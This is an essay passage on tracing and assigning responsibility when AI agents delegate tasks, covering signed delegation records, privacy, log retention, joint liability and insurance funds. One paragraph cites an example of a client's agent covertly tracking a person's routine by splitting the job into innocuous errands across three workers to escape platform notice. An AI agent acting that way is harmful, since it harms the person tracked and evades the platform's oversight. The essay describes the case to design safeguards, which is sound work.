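The record proves that someone used Ana's login to permit a certain kind of act, but not that Ana was holding the phone or understood the permission. It also cannot show that Ben read the label or why the assistant wrote the number it did. A photograph's hash shows that nobody has changed the picture since the upload, but an old or staged photograph would also have a valid hash.

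An action can also be permitted without there being a good reason for it. Jonas's instruction to leave his mother's study alone became, after several handovers, an order to clear it last. If every assistant had signed its message, the siblings could find the handover at which the condition disappeared, but the papers would still be gone. To prevent the loss, the permission itself would have had to exclude the study, so that the clearance firm could not accept a job that included it.

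*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that, in longer chains, a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the clearance firm's booking agent keeps no reliable record, no one can trace the crew's instructions to Jonas with certainty, even if everyone else signed carefully. *AI Identity* also reports that the lack of a standard format for delegation chains is holding back companies' use of them.

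### Privacy and cost

A record that helps Ben prove his innocence also reveals where he was, what Ana ordered and how she lives. If she uses the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine the records of her errands into a detailed profile. She could use a different identifier with each service and let the identity provider reveal her name only in a dispute. That protects her from the platform but requires her to trust the provider, which would then know about all her delegations.

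Privacy can also protect people who don't deserve it. In an example from JURIST, a client's agent has someone's daily routine tracked by splitting the job into harmless-looking errands for three workers. A platform could notice the pattern if all three errands carried the same client identifier, but would probably miss it if the client appeared under three names. A reasonable compromise is to let the platform link a client's jobs on its own site but not on others.

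The time limits for keeping logs and for suing also conflict. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who may be liable, usually within ten years of the product going on the market. A company could therefore lawfully delete a decisive log before the victim knew they had a case. Keeping every log for ten years would be expensive and intrusive, so it might be better to delete most logs early and keep those connected with a complaint.

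Signing a message takes very little effort, but every service that receives it must be able to check the signature, and someone has to read the records after an accident. After the Hugging Face incident, signatures would have made it easier to establish who posted what on the agents' message board, but the material would not have been much quicker to understand. For a $25 errand, a short record of the request, the limits and the result is probably worth keeping, while a transcript of every step may not be.

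### When tracing fails

In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to an agent that distributes it among thousands of other agents. No one can then easily reconstruct what happened. Joint liability and compulsory insurance can compensate a victim without a full reconstruction.

If several parties are jointly and severally liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the rest. Suppose a court holds Ana's employer, the developer and Ben jointly liable for a $900 vase and sets their shares at 30%, 60% and 10%. The neighbour can collect the full $900 from the employer, which can then claim $540 from the developer and $90 from Ben. If the developer is bankrupt, the employer bears that loss rather than the neighbour. The Product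 Liability Directive provides for joint liability among the companies it makes liable, but national law determines whether Ana's employer or Ben could be included.

Joint liability gives companies a reason to choose partners who can pay and to keep records that prove the others' shares of responsibility. It can be harsh on a solvent company that contributed little. It helps only if the victim can identify at least one liable party, so it does nothing for someone injured by an accident nobody could have prevented.

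Compulsory insurance can cover that accident if the policy pays whenever a certain kind of system does damage, without requiring proof of fault. Its weakness is that the same error may affect many users at once. If 1,000 people's assistants each have a 1% chance of causing a $900 loss, the expected cost is $9 a person whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the insurer will very rarely have to pay more than $20,000. If all the assistants fail together, there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $900,000, and one with only $20,000 in reserve would go bankrupt and leave most of the claims unpaid.

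Keith describes a proposal to draw on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under it, each reactor's operator carries private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators contribute to a common fund. AI developers could contribute to a similar fund according to how widely people use their models. Each developer would then help pay for its competitors' mistakes, which would give it an interest in strict safety rules for everyone but weaken its own incentive to be careful. Charging developers with worse safety records more would restore some of that incentive.

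Insurance also requires someone to pay the premium. Weinstock and his colleagues compare AI systems with animals in medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from ownerless foxes and wolves. An agent that keeps hiring people after its owner dies is more like the ownerless animals. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when no liable party exists or the liable party cannot pay. A fee on each new agent could finance such a scheme, since the agent would still have an owner to pay it.
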